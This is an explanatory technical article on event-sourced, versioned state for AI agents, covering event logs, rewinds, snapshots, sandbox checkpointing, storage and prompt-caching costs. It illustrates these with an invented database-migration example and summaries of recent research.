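# Versioned, event-sourced state for AI agents: rewinding to a known-good point

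## What an agent's state is, and why it may have to be rewound

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it calls tools, reads their results and decides on the next step, sometimes for hours. Versioned, event-sourced state is a way of storing what the agent accumulates (its conversation, its notes, the facts it has saved, the files it has changed) so that an operator can return it to an earlier moment and let it continue from there. The software adds each change to an event log, an ordered record that only grows, and computes the agent's state from that log, usually with stored copies of the state called snapshots. A checkpoint is a position the system can return to, and rewinding means making an earlier checkpoint current again.

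Programmers have had tools of this kind for decades in databases, business software and version control, but agents need them to undo a new sort of fault. A wrong conclusion early in a task looks exactly like a right one in storage, and later steps build on it without any program raising an error.

### The loop and the four kinds of state

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, builds the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of state, and schedules checks and recovery. In each turn, it assembles the input, a text called the context, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a database query. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the conversation and assembles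 the next context.

The model keeps no record of its own between these calls. If something from step 12 is to have any influence at step 20, it has to come back in through the context or through a tool. This is what makes rewinding possible at all, since everything that needs restoring sits outside the model, in four places:

- The context is the text the model receives at one call: instructions, conversation, tool results and working notes.
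- Working notes are the plan, the to-do list and the running summary for the current task. The harness copies them into the context, and they often outlive the conversation they came from, because harnesses drop or condense old messages to save room.
- Long-term memory holds facts and summaries outside the context, for later steps or later sessions.
- The workspace is the files and running programs the agent works on.

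### A migration that goes wrong at step 12

In an invented but ordinary example, which later sections also use, an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. The job takes 40 steps. The new database is not yet live and counts as part of the workspace.

| Step | What the agent does | Where the error now sits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Studies the old records and prepares the new tables | Nowhere |
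| 12 | Concludes from an outdated document that amounts are in dollars (they are in cents) | Context |
| 13 | Saves this as a fact | Long-term memory |
| 14–30 | Builds on it: plan, conversion script, loaded records | Working notes and workspace |
| 31 | Emails a report to the finance department | Finance's inbox, outside all four |
| 32–40 | Finishes the job | All of the above |

After step 40, someone notices that every customer's charges are 100 times too large. A charge of $49.99, which the old database stored as 4999 cents, now reads $4,999. Nothing crashed. If the agent wrote a test comparing the old figures with the new ones, it passed, because the numbers match and only the unit is wrong.

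The last state before the error is the end of step 11. An operator could repair the damage piece by piece, but any piece left unrepaired can reintroduce the error in the others. If the operator corrects only the database, the agent will still read in its memory next month that amounts are in dollars. Even if the operator also deletes the memory entry, the conversion script still contains the same mistake. A rewind returns all four places to the same moment, but it also discards 29 steps of work, much of which may have been sound.

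### How early errors travel

The example's timing is realistic. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections to find the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, compared with 30% in the example (step 12 of 40). The symptom became visible a median of 67% of the run later. They cite *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, for the same pattern of early error and late symptom. The delay tends to mislead tools that search for the fault. When the diagnosis program in *TrajAudit* (2026) picked the wrong step, that step was too late in 81% of cases.

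In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and none of these responses fully removed the faulty state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop recurred in another form. This is probably the best argument for restoring state with an outside mechanism rather than relying on the agent to correct itself. The evidence is limited because a language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for its agreement with human annotators. However, in the runs where they could compare, their fault location fell within one step of an independent human label 59% of the time.

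Long-term memory makes matters worse. In controlled experiments, *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in the memory of an agent that handles text and images. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of them were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the tainted record. The failure rate rose by 68 percentage points over the control when the agent had no other evidence, and by 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. The memory entry from step 13 is the more harmful case if nothing else in memory mentions the unit, which is likely.

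In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two routes by which an error can persist, through the memory system and through the user's later questions. They built 144 multi-turn conversations and replaced one answer with a version containing a single false proposition. They gave the false version to the memory system, to the generator of the user's next question, to both, or to neither. Its influence generally faded over the following turns, but more slowly through memory, and an error that had vanished from normal replies could still surface under a direct question. Restoring the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the questions removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. The models were small (seven billion parameters), so the exact shares may not hold for others. The results suggest that a rewind has to cover the conversation as well as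 the memory, since restoring the memory alone left over a quarter of the error.

An agent can also repeat a stored error in new memory entries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which a stored error affects later behaviour, from reproduction, in which the agent writes the error into memory again in a new form. Suppose the agent infers a general rule from the migration, "this company keeps amounts in dollars". The rule affects its next few jobs, and the agent derives it again when it later summarises those jobs. Deleting the original entry then achieves little. The paper claims only that errors can grow this way, not that they always do.

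However, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it. These judgments are based on old records, since nobody re-ran the agents. The same problem could arise in the migration, where the outdated document is still there at the end of step 11, and an agent that resumes with nothing changed may well open it again.

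### Three borrowed techniques

Event sourcing comes from business software. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) explains the idea with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary program overwrites a ship's location at each move. An event-sourced one also stores every departure and arrival in order, and allows only events to change the data. It can then rebuild its current state from scratch, work out where every ship was on a given day, or replace a mistaken event and replay the later ones. This works only if the same code, given the same events, produces the same state, and Fowler treats changes to the code and answers from outside systems as complications that need special handling. An agent can break this assumption because a model decides what happens next, and it may respond differently each time. Correcting a past event is also harder. A ship's arrival in Hong Kong is still true if a clerk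 mistyped an entry about San Francisco, but the agent took steps 14 to 30 because of step 12. If step 12 were corrected from "dollars" to "cents", replaying those later steps would still produce a script written for dollars.

The write-ahead log has a narrower purpose, which is to recover a database after a crash. The database writes a description of each change to a log on disk before it alters the stored tables. When it restarts, it repeats the changes of finished transactions and cancels those of unfinished ones. Tacnode's *What Is Event Sourcing?*, a vendor's glossary entry, treats this as the same principle as event sourcing, applied inside the database. This method assumes structured data with a clear test of soundness, namely whether a transaction finished and whether a record is intact. Much of an agent's state is prose, and Wang and colleagues point out that an intact item can still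 be wrong, since its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. The memory entry of step 13 is wrong in this way, but its write completed and the record is undamaged, so crash recovery would restore it unchanged.

Version control systems such as Git let programmers change the same source code without destroying each other's work. A commit records the state of a set of files and points to the commit before it. A branch is a separate line of commits, so different changes can start from the same point. Fowler counts version control as a common example of event sourcing and likens alternative timelines to branches. Branching works well for agents, because an operator can start a second attempt from step 11 and keep the failed one for inspection. Merging works less well. Version control combines branches by comparing lines of text, and a person has to decide what to do when both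 branches have changed the same lines. Merging two conversations this way produces a dialogue that never took place, and if one memory file records dollars and the other cents, the two may merge without the mismatch being flagged as a conflict.

### How little of the research offers a way back

The techniques are old, but few agent systems use them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works, most of them published between 2023 and June 2026, on agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions. Of these, 269 cover retrieving state, 200 cover writing it and 66 cover forgetting it. Only 27, about 6%, offer any form of rollback, and none of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

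The figure of 27 is an estimate. When a second person independently coded a sample of 236 works, the two coders agreed on 11 of the 19 that either had marked for rollback. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for rollback, including in the literature on databases and distributed systems, which should have raised the count. Even if the count were several times as high, rollback would still be far behind retrieval. Commercial assistants seem similar. According to their public documentation, users can usually edit memories or switch memory off, but can rarely undo an external action that a memory influenced.

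Ding and colleagues also note that the 27 lump together three operations that differ greatly in difficulty. Internal-state rollback reverts a stored fact or a decision about how to condense stored material. In the migration, it would remove the entry from step 13. Workflow rollback offsets the completed steps of a partly finished task, for example by deleting the records already loaded. External-effect rollback undoes something that has already happened in the outside world, such as a payment. It is the rarest of the three, and it is hardly possible for the report that finance received at step 31, because the operator can send a correction but cannot undo the reading of the first email.

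## The event log as the source of an agent's state

An agent's state is event-sourced when the harness can compute it from the log, given a fixed starting point. Call the starting state S₀, the events e₁, e₂ and so on, and the function that applies one event to a state f. The state after n events is then

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

The harness applies f to S₀ and the first event, then to the result and the second event, and so on to the end of the log. Programmers call this a fold. To recover an earlier state, the harness stops sooner. For example, stopping after event 32 gives S₃₂. In practice, the harness usually starts from a snapshot to save time, which does not change the result.

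The fold always gives the same answer only if f uses only its two inputs, so f must not read the clock, query a database or call the model. The model's unpredictability doesn't affect the result, because its reply is already in the log and f just copies it into the state. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, states this as a proposition and calls it the trivial base case, since it leaves open how the log came about and whether anyone can safely run the steps again. Nakajima, who had presented ActiveGraph, an agent framework of this type, in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), then cut each of 5,540 public logs of agent runs at every possible position. All 317,296 cuts met the conditions for rebuilding the state at that point. This is a useful test of the code, but the property itself follows from the definition.

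### Traces and stores that overwrite

Most agent software already keeps a trace, a record of model and tool calls that developers read when something breaks. The program changes its state and separately logs the change. Fowler accepts that such a log file can provide an adequate history. Event sourcing also requires every state change to start from an event.

In the migration, a trace might contain the line "step 13: memory updated" while the fact exists only in the memory store. If someone deletes the store, the fact can't be recovered from that line. A trace that includes the fact is better, but it is still incomplete if another part of the program writes to memory without adding a line, and nobody is likely to notice the gap until they need the log. A practical way to test the log is to delete the computed state and rebuild it from the log alone.

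Other software keeps only the current conversation and edits it in place. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has an operation that removes the latest item from a stored conversation and returns it. A developer can use this to undo a message, but the store no longer contains what was removed. Google warns users of Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, that rewinding is destructive to the session's history. Rewinding this way restores the old state, but the operator loses the evidence of what went wrong.

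### What an event contains

An event must contain enough information for f to apply it and for a person to understand it later. The last column shows the event from step 13, when the agent saves the wrong unit.

| Field | Purpose | Step 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Lets the harness recognise an event it has already applied | evt-7f3a |
| Order | Gives the event's position in the log | 36 |
| Time | Tells people when it happened | 14:02:11 |
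| Actor | Names the agent, user, tool or program that produced it | Migration agent |
| Kind and payload | Hold the change itself | Memory write: amount_unit = dollars |
| Cause | Points to the event that led to it | Event 35 |
| Versions | Identify the model, prompt, tools and event format in use | Model release, prompt 7, memory tool 2, format 3 |

The identifier matters when a connection fails and the harness sends the same event twice. In Nakajima's design, f ignores the repeat, although the software still reports a duplicate identifier as a fault in the log. Timestamps cannot replace the order of events in the log, because parallel agents may write several events in the same second and their clocks may disagree.

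The payload needs the new value but not the old one. Fowler points out that an event such as "set the account to $110" contains too little information to be reversed, whereas "add $10" can be reversed by subtraction. A fold doesn't need to reverse events, because it rebuilds an earlier state by replaying them from the start and stopping at that point.

Formats in use tend to have fewer fields than this list. Nakajima's has an identifier, a run, a sequence number, a kind, a cause and an emitter (the actor). Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, records an author and the request that the event belongs to. The versions are easy to leave out because a harness can run for a long time before anyone needs them.

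### The migration as a log

Suppose that the first ten steps of the migration produced 30 events. Steps 11 to 14 might then look like this:

| Event | Step | Kind | Actor | Cause | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 11 | Tool call | Agent | 30 | Create the table "charges" |
| 32 | 11 | Tool result | Database | 31 | Table created |
| 33 | 12 | Tool call | Agent | 32 | Open the billing guide |
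| 34 | 12 | Tool result | File reader | 33 | Text of the outdated guide |
| 35 | 12 | Model reply | Agent | 34 | "Amounts are in dollars" |
| 36 | 13 | Memory write | Agent | 35 | amount_unit = dollars |
| 37 | 14 | Change to notes | Agent | 35 | Plan: copy amounts unchanged |

The context and the long-term memory are projections of this one log, and the harness computes each with a different f. The memory function sets an entry for each memory write and leaves the memory unchanged for every other event. The context function adds the text of each event meant for the model, including changes to the working notes, and skips the rest.

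| After event | The context ends with | Memory entry for the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | "Table created" | None |
| 34 | Text of the outdated guide | None |
| 35 | "Amounts are in dollars" | None |
| 36 | "Amounts are in dollars" | Dollars |
| 37 | "Plan: copy amounts unchanged" | Dollars |

The harness returns to the end of step 11 by computing both projections up to event 32. Neither contains the error, so nobody has to find and delete the memory entry.

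An operator can also write a new projection after the failure, such as a list of all events whose chain of causes leads back to event 34. That list would include the memory entry and the plan, which have only their origin in common. The list is reliable only if the harness recorded the causes correctly, which is difficult because a model's reply depends on the whole context and the harness can only estimate which part of it mattered.

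The database is harder to restore. Event 31 contains the command that created a table, but f does not run commands, so the fold produces only a description of the table. The workspace can be restored only if the events include the changed contents or the harness keeps separate copies.

### Shortening a conversation without losing it

If a harness overwrites old messages with a summary to save room, a later rewind can't bring them back. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, avoids this. Its condenser logs an event that lists which earlier events to leave out and supplies a summary to replace them. The harness applies this instruction whenever it assembles the context, while the log keeps every original message.

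Suppose the harness condenses events 1 to 40 of the migration at step 20, and the summary reads "Tables ready. Amounts are in dollars." The model then receives the conclusion without the guide it came from, so it is less likely to detect that the guide was out of date. If the operator returns to event 32, the fold stops before the condensation and the original messages reappear. If the harness had overwritten those messages, the operator could recover only the summary, which contains the error.

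OpenHands separates events that the model receives from internal ones. The model receives the system prompt, messages, tool calls, tool results and summaries. Internal events include condensation records, pauses and changes to the harness's settings. The agent, its tools and its model settings stay constant during a conversation, and everything that changes is in a single object, ConversationState.

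However, that object is only partly event-sourced. Besides the log, it holds fields such as the agent's status and the rule for when a user must approve an action. The harness saves these fields in one file, which it overwrites whenever one of them changes. To resume a conversation, it loads the file and replays the events. This works after a crash, when the latest values are the right ones. If the harness rewound to event 32, the file would still hold the values from the end of the run, unless the harness reconstructed the earlier values from the internal events.

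Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues measured the speed of this design by passing 39,870 events from 433 recorded conversations through the storage code that OpenHands uses in production. The conversations came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems.

| Operation | Median | Longest conversation (358 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Write one event | 0.20 ms | Not given |
| Rebuild the state | 4.1 ms | 18.9 ms |
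| Recover after a crash | 7.4 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Storage used | 380 KB | 3.4 MB |

Crash recovery takes longer than a plain rebuild because the harness also looks for tool calls that never received a result. According to the paper's text, recovery takes under 20 milliseconds even for the longest conversation, which fits the rebuild time in its table but not the recovery time. The difference hardly matters when a model call takes 1 to 30 seconds. The rebuild and recovery times cover only the conversation, not restoring files or running programs.

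The reliability results are weaker evidence for event sourcing. The old and new versions of OpenHands served users side by side for 15 days, and the new one had a 61% lower rate of failures attributable to the system (30 per 1,000 conversations, compared with 78). Most of the failures that disappeared had come from network communication between the agent and a separate runtime. The new version runs the two together, which would have removed those failures with or without an event log. Both versions solved 68.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified using Claude Sonnet 4, so the redesign did not change the agent's capability in that comparison.

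### A rewind that adds to the log

If events never leave the log, a rewind must also be an event. Suppose the migration ends at event 120 and the operator appends event 121, "rewind to 32". The harness now needs a rule for which events still count toward the agent's state.

live(n) is the list of events that count after event n. If eₙ is an ordinary event, live(n) is live(n−1) followed by eₙ. If eₙ is a rewind to event k, live(n) = live(k). The harness folds f over this list instead of the whole log. After event 121, a rewind to event 32, it uses events 1 to 32 and arrives at S₃₂, even though the log has 121 entries. If the operator next writes "amounts are in cents" as event 122, the list becomes events 1 to 32 followed by 122. The operator can also undo the rewind with a later "rewind to 120", which brings back the whole failed attempt.

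*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that follows this approach. Its log starts with the system prompt, and only one process may write to it. That process stores each record before starting the action the record authorises, so a crash cannot leave an action unrecorded. When the runtime assembles the context, it drops records that a rewind has retracted, replaces condensed messages with summaries and leaves out its own bookkeeping.

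The runtime can then continue, rewind or fork an agent with the same fold over different stretches of the log. It uses all the live records to continue and those up to the target to rewind. To fork, it gives a new agent the records up to a chosen point. This leaves developers only one piece of code to get right. They seldom test code that, like a separate restore function, runs only when something has gone wrong.

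L3M supports this mostly through its design and proofs. The team wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about a program, and one of their theorems is that nothing after the target survives a rewind. In experiments on 37 command-line tasks, they measured how much an agent could do with restricted tools and how much extra work it took to review its actions, but not whether agents that rewind finish more tasks.

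The weakness of hiding events by a rule is that every program that reads the log has to apply the rule. Google's Agent Development Kit can return a session to its state before a chosen request. In a *Feature Request*, a developer reported that the annulled events stay in the session's event list after a rewind. Any program that reads the list directly gets these "ghost" events, and the developer's team had needed more than 15 lines of code to filter them out. In the documentation for ADK-TS, a separate framework with a similar rewind, IQAI presents keeping the events as an advantage because the history remains available for audits.

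Both are right, and the migration shows why the complaint matters. Suppose a nightly job searches old conversations for facts worth remembering. If it reads the raw log, it will find "amounts are in dollars" in event 35 and may save it to memory again, even though the operator rewound the agent to remove it. The job should read a projection, like every other part of the system.

### Checking a projection against its log

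Anyone can check a stored projection by recomputing it from the log. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) presents a system for managing programming agents in which this check is central. Its agents have no permission to write files or state. They submit proposals in a fixed format to an ordinary program called the orchestrator, which validates them, appends events to the log, changes the files and updates a task board. To verify the board, the orchestrator folds the log again and writes the result in a standard form, with sorted keys and no spaces. It then compares the result's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, with the hash stored in the board.

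A match is good evidence that the board follows from the log, but no evidence that the log is correct. A task marked as complete would pass the check even if the work were wrong. The hash also does not cover the contents of the project's files, so someone could change the code without changing the hash.

The two case studies are small. In one, three agents built a landing page in 9 tasks and 49 events. In the other, four agents worked in parallel on a clinical dashboard and produced 86 events. The check passed in both, although the agents had completed only 31 of the dashboard's 50 tasks. This shows that the scheme can work in practice, but dos Santos Filho compared it with other systems only by listing their features and did not report any rewinds.

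The second project also shows the risk of leaving too much out of a log. It has 5 event types, down from 15 in the first. File writes were among those dropped, on the grounds that a reader can infer them from the sequence of claimed and completed tasks. But a reader can infer only that an agent probably changed some files, not what it wrote in them, so the shorter log can be used to rebuild the task board but not the project's files.

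In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), dos Santos Filho applies the idea to developers who switch between coding agents from different companies. The software copies the visible messages from each agent's own records into a shared log. It uses the log to compute a summary of the current state, a handover note for the next agent, a list of decisions and a list of tasks. Nobody edits these documents by hand. To add a decision, an agent runs a command that appends an event, and the software recomputes the documents.

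This is event sourcing for the decisions and tasks, but only a trace of the coding agents. The log omits their tool calls and internal state, so they can't be restored from it. The tool also lacks the earlier system's hash-checked rebuild, which dos Santos Filho lists as future work. The evidence is a log of 570 events from the tool's own development. It shows that agents could review each other's work through a shared log, but dos Santos Filho did not compare this with pasting the context from one agent to another.

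### When the code that reads the log changes

In the formula at the start of this section, f is fixed, but in practice developers change it with almost every release, so the same events can produce a different state.

Suppose that a week after the migration, the agent prepares invoices and reads the unit from its memory. The next release of the harness omits memory entries that have no source, including the one from step 13. An operator who then recomputes the invoice job's context gets a text that does not mention the unit, and cannot see why the agent billed in dollars. The log is undamaged and the computation is repeatable, but the result differs from what the model received.

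Fowler advises fixing bugs in the code and processing the old events again, so that the state becomes what it should have been. This is clearly right for ships, but for an agent it depends on what the operator wants. An operator who wants to continue from event 32 should probably use the corrected code, but one who wants to know why the model gave a certain reply needs the context with its original mistakes, because the model was responding to that text. A better model for the second case is Fowler's treatment of rules that change over time, such as a fee that rises on a certain date, where the program looks up the rule that applied when the event occurred. A harness could do the same if each event recorded the version of the code and the old versions were still available. It could also store every request exactly as sent, which is simpler but repeats a great deal of text.

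L3M logs the assembled system prompt, so the original prompt can be recovered even if the prompt files later change. But it does not log the short notes it adds to each request, which vary by model. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a request exactly requires those notes and the version of the code that rendered it.

Changes to the event format cause a different problem. Around 120 of the 570 events in ESAA-Conversational's log have no agent identifier, partly because some are older than the field. dos Santos Filho wrote extra code to handle old events, but topic search still filtered them incorrectly until an agent found the defect. The public version avoids the problem by starting with an empty log, which doesn't help a company that already has a year of events. A harness can convert old events to the new format as it reads them, without changing the log, but it can't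 recover an agent identifier that was never recorded.

ESAA includes the format version in the data it hashes, so an upgrade that changes the version would make an old task board fail the hash check. The orchestrator would report a mismatch, and the operator would still have to find out whether someone had altered the data or only updated the program.

Sometimes the change comes from outside the agent's code. In the OpenHands trial, most of the new version's remaining errors came from a fault in condensation that appeared when a model provider added constraints on the messages it accepts. The developers fixed the fault by changing their code. Keeping the old code would not have helped those conversations continue, because the provider's new rules also applied to old histories. An operator can use an old version of f to see what the model once received, but the provider may no longer accept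 that text as input.

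## What storing, restoring and re-running cost

Keeping every event takes little storage because the events are text. If an agent runs for 200 steps and each step adds 4 KB to its state, the whole log is 0.8 MB, less than a phone photo. The snapshots that a harness adds to speed up restoring, and the model calls that follow a rewind, use more resources.

### Four ways to store 200 steps

| What the harness stores | Space | Work to restore a step |
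|---|---|---|
| The log alone | 0.8 MB | Apply the events of up to 200 steps |
| A full snapshot after every step | 80.4 MB | Load one snapshot |
| The log and a snapshot every 20 steps | 5.2 MB | Load one snapshot, then apply the events of up to 19 steps |
| Each piece of content once, and a list of pieces for every step | 1.4 MB | Load one list and up to 200 pieces |

Full snapshots take so much space because each one repeats everything before it. The harness writes the 4 KB from step 1 two hundred times, the 4 KB from step 2 another 199 times, and so on. If each of N steps adds d kilobytes, the total is

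d × (1 + 2 + … + N) = d × N(N + 1)/2

This storage grows with the square of the run's length. A 400-step run needs 321 MB, four times as much as a 200-step run, while its log is only twice as large.

With a snapshot every 20 steps, the harness writes ten snapshots of 80 KB, 160 KB and so on up to 800 KB, which take up 4.4 MB in addition to the log. Snapshot storage still grows quadratically with the number of steps, but a snapshot every K steps takes up about 1/K as much space as one at every step.

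The harness avoids most of the repetition by storing each piece of content once under its hash. A snapshot is only a list of these hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the 200 lists take 0.64 MB in total.

The log alone is often enough to restore a conversation, since OpenHands rebuilt one with 358 events in under 19 milliseconds. Full snapshots are still common. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the full value of every part of the state at each step by default, according to its developer, LangChain. *Delta Channels* (Runkle, 2026) describes an alternative for LangGraph that stores only the changes, plus a full snapshot at a fixed interval. In a simulated coding session of 200 turns, this reduced storage from 5.3 GB to 129 MB with a snapshot every 50 steps. In a lighter workload, the saving grew from 6-fold at 10 turns to 41-fold at 500. The saving can't exceed roughly the number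 of steps between snapshots. This is a vendor's benchmark that used a mock model and kept its storage in memory. It measured bytes, so it supports the claim about space better than the claim that restoring is practically as fast as before.

The number of snapshots per message can affect storage as much as the length of the conversation. In *Help Needed*, a post on LangChain's forum, a user reported about 30 GB of checkpoints for 36,542 messages in 16,000 conversations. The average conversation had only two or three messages, too few for quadratic growth to add much, but the software had written almost eight checkpoints per message.

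Capping the context reduces the storage that full snapshots need. If the state in the 200-step example stops growing when it reaches 200 KB at step 50, every later snapshot is also 200 KB. The snapshots then total 35 MB instead of 80 MB, and after step 50 the total grows linearly with the number of steps.

However, limiting the context doesn't necessarily limit the size of the stored state. In Runkle's benchmark, the harness moved large search results out of the conversation and into files, but those files were also part of the state, so each full snapshot still contained them. If the harness stores changes instead of full snapshots, removing a message from the context adds another change to store. *DeltaChannel + RemoveMessage message compression*, another thread on LangChain's forum, also distinguishes what the model reads from what is on disk.

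### Copying files and running programs

Restoring the workspace from a log is much slower, because the harness has to run the old commands again. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this on recorded coding sessions. Restoring took 14.2 seconds on average. Repeating earlier actions took 51% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and copying files took 4%.

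DeltaBox is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent runs programs. Its design is based on how little changes between steps. In the sessions Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory of running processes.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. At each checkpoint, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty, writable one on top. When the agent edits a file, the file system copies only the 4 KB blocks that change into the new layer. To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox selects that checkpoint's layers and adds a fresh one, without copying any files.

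To checkpoint an agent's memory, DeltaBox duplicates the agent's process and freezes the duplicate. The two share memory until one changes a page, so the duplicate takes up little room at first. DeltaBox also writes the changes in memory to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen process. To restore, it duplicates the frozen process and switches the files back before the new process continues, since a program whose memory and files came from different moments might act on files that no longer exist.

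| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| E2B, incremental snapshots of a virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, incremental snapshots of a virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU, a Linux tool that saves processes, with file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Firecracker, incremental snapshots of a virtual machine | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| File copies and repeated commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

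If the frozen process is gone, DeltaBox restores from disk in 9.3 ms. A checkpoint takes 10.8 ms but doesn't delay the agent, because DeltaBox makes it while the agent waits for the model's reply. Dong and colleagues ran E2B and CubeSandbox on their own server, so the figures for those two may differ from those of the hosted services.

The benefit depends on how often an agent rewinds. The recorded sessions came from a search method that tries many routes and returns to earlier ones, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores per session. DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time spent on model calls and actions, E2B 64–86% and CubeSandbox 74–104%. The migration needs only one rewind, so a half-second wait for it would hardly matter. Its checkpoints would matter more, because 40 checkpoints at E2B's speed would delay the agent by 43 seconds in total.

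DeltaBox uses extra memory to achieve its speed. Without a limit on frozen processes, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can save space by skipping snapshots after steps that only read files, which made up 77% of the checkpoints in one measurement, but restoring to such a step then requires repeating the reads. It also covers only the task's own files and processes, so the migration's new database would need separate snapshots if it ran on another server.

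### What the model has to read again

After the harness rebuilds the state, the model has to reread the restored context and the agent has to rerun the later steps. Both usually cost far more than rebuilding the state.

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose each step of the 40-step migration adds a thousand tokens to the context, so that call k reads k thousand tokens. The whole run then reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 thousand tokens. Returning to the end of step 11 instead of starting over saves 11 of the 40 calls, or 27.5%, but only 8% of the input, because those 11 calls read just 66,000 tokens. The other 29 calls read 754,000 tokens. The first of them, call 12, reads the 11,000 tokens of restored context and a thousand new ones.

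The share of input saved is roughly the square of the share of steps saved, so returning to the midpoint saves about a quarter of the input. Errors tend to occur early, so rewinding often saves little money. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the median error came 18% of the way through, and rewinding to that point would save about 3% of the input.

### Reusing what the model has already read

The 8% figure is based on the model processing its whole context from scratch at every call. Providers avoid most of this work with prompt caching. The model computes intermediate values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider keeps these values for the beginning of a request, called the prefix, and reuses them if a later request starts with exactly the same text.

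OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to write a prefix to the cache with the default lifetime on its models since GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the same price. Reading the prefix back usually costs a tenth of the normal rate. In the migration, each call would then read the earlier context from the cache and write a thousand new tokens to it.

| Way to continue | Calls | Input without caching | Input with caching |
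|---|---|---|---|
| Start over | 40 | 820 | 128 |
| Rewind, prefix still cached | 29 | 754 | 109 |
| Rewind, prefix no longer cached | 29 | 754 | 121 |

The last two columns give the price in thousands of normal input tokens. If the prefix is still in the cache, the rewind saves 15% of the input price instead of 8%. If the prefix has left the cache, call 12 has to write all 12,000 tokens to it again, and the saving falls to 5%. Cheaper cache reads bring the saving closer to 27.5%, the share of calls saved, because the price then depends mostly on new text. Anthropic lists cache reads for Claude Fable 5.1 at 2.5% of the normal input rate, and at that rate the rewind would save about 22%.

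Rewinding works well with caching because it returns to text the model has already processed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that a rewind in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, shortens the conversation to an earlier turn, so the next request reuses the cache entry from that turn. Every call made since that turn has also read the same prefix and reset its expiry timer. Restoring files as well doesn't affect the cache, because their contents enter the context only when the model reads them.

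A rewind can still lose the cache in several ways:

- The entry expires. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes, or one hour at a higher write price (Claude Code uses the hour by default for the main conversation within a subscription's limits). OpenAI's default minimum is 30 minutes, with 12 hours as the dearer option.
- The operator changes something near the start of the request, such as the system prompt or the tool definitions. A different model also has to process everything again, because each model has its own cache.
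- The harness condensed the conversation after the checkpoint. Later calls began with the summary instead of the old messages, so they didn't reset the old entry's timer.

If nobody notices the migration's wrong charges until the next morning, the cache will almost certainly be empty, so 5% is the more realistic saving. If the operator acts before the cache empties, the correction "amounts are in cents" should go after the restored context, because adding it to the system prompt would change the beginning of the request and make the model reprocess everything after it.

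Reusing the cache also depends on where the history is cut. Anthropic and OpenAI save prefixes only at certain points, such as the end of a message, and look for a match only at a limited number of earlier points. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a forum post, a user sent two prompts with the same first 3,887 tokens and different endings, and the second reused no cached tokens. This is only one user's test, but it is consistent with how the providers save prefixes. A harness that rewinds to the end of a complete step should usually find a cache entry.

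### The energy needed for a correct result

Saving calls is worthwhile only if the agent still finishes the job correctly. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) divide the energy of all runs, including failed ones, by the number that end correctly. They gave agents tasks such as managing files and booking travel, and interrupted each run with one temporary fault, either at the second call or about 70% of the way through. The fault was a malformed model reply, a rejected request, a tool error or a tool timeout.

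They compared four ways to recover, each with the prompt cache kept or cleared. A restart began the task again. A resume kept everything and continued with an error notice, and a grounded resume added the current state of the affected tools to that notice. The rewind, which they call rollback, returned the conversation and the tools to their state at the start of the user request that the fault interrupted.

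The main experiment used 30 tasks and Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized open model. The results after a late tool error, with the cache kept, show why the measure matters:

| Recovery | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 of 30 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Resume | 24 of 30 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |
| Grounded resume | 26 of 30 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Rewind | 27 of 30 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |

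A resume used the least energy per run, but failed more often, so the rewind was cheaper per correct result.

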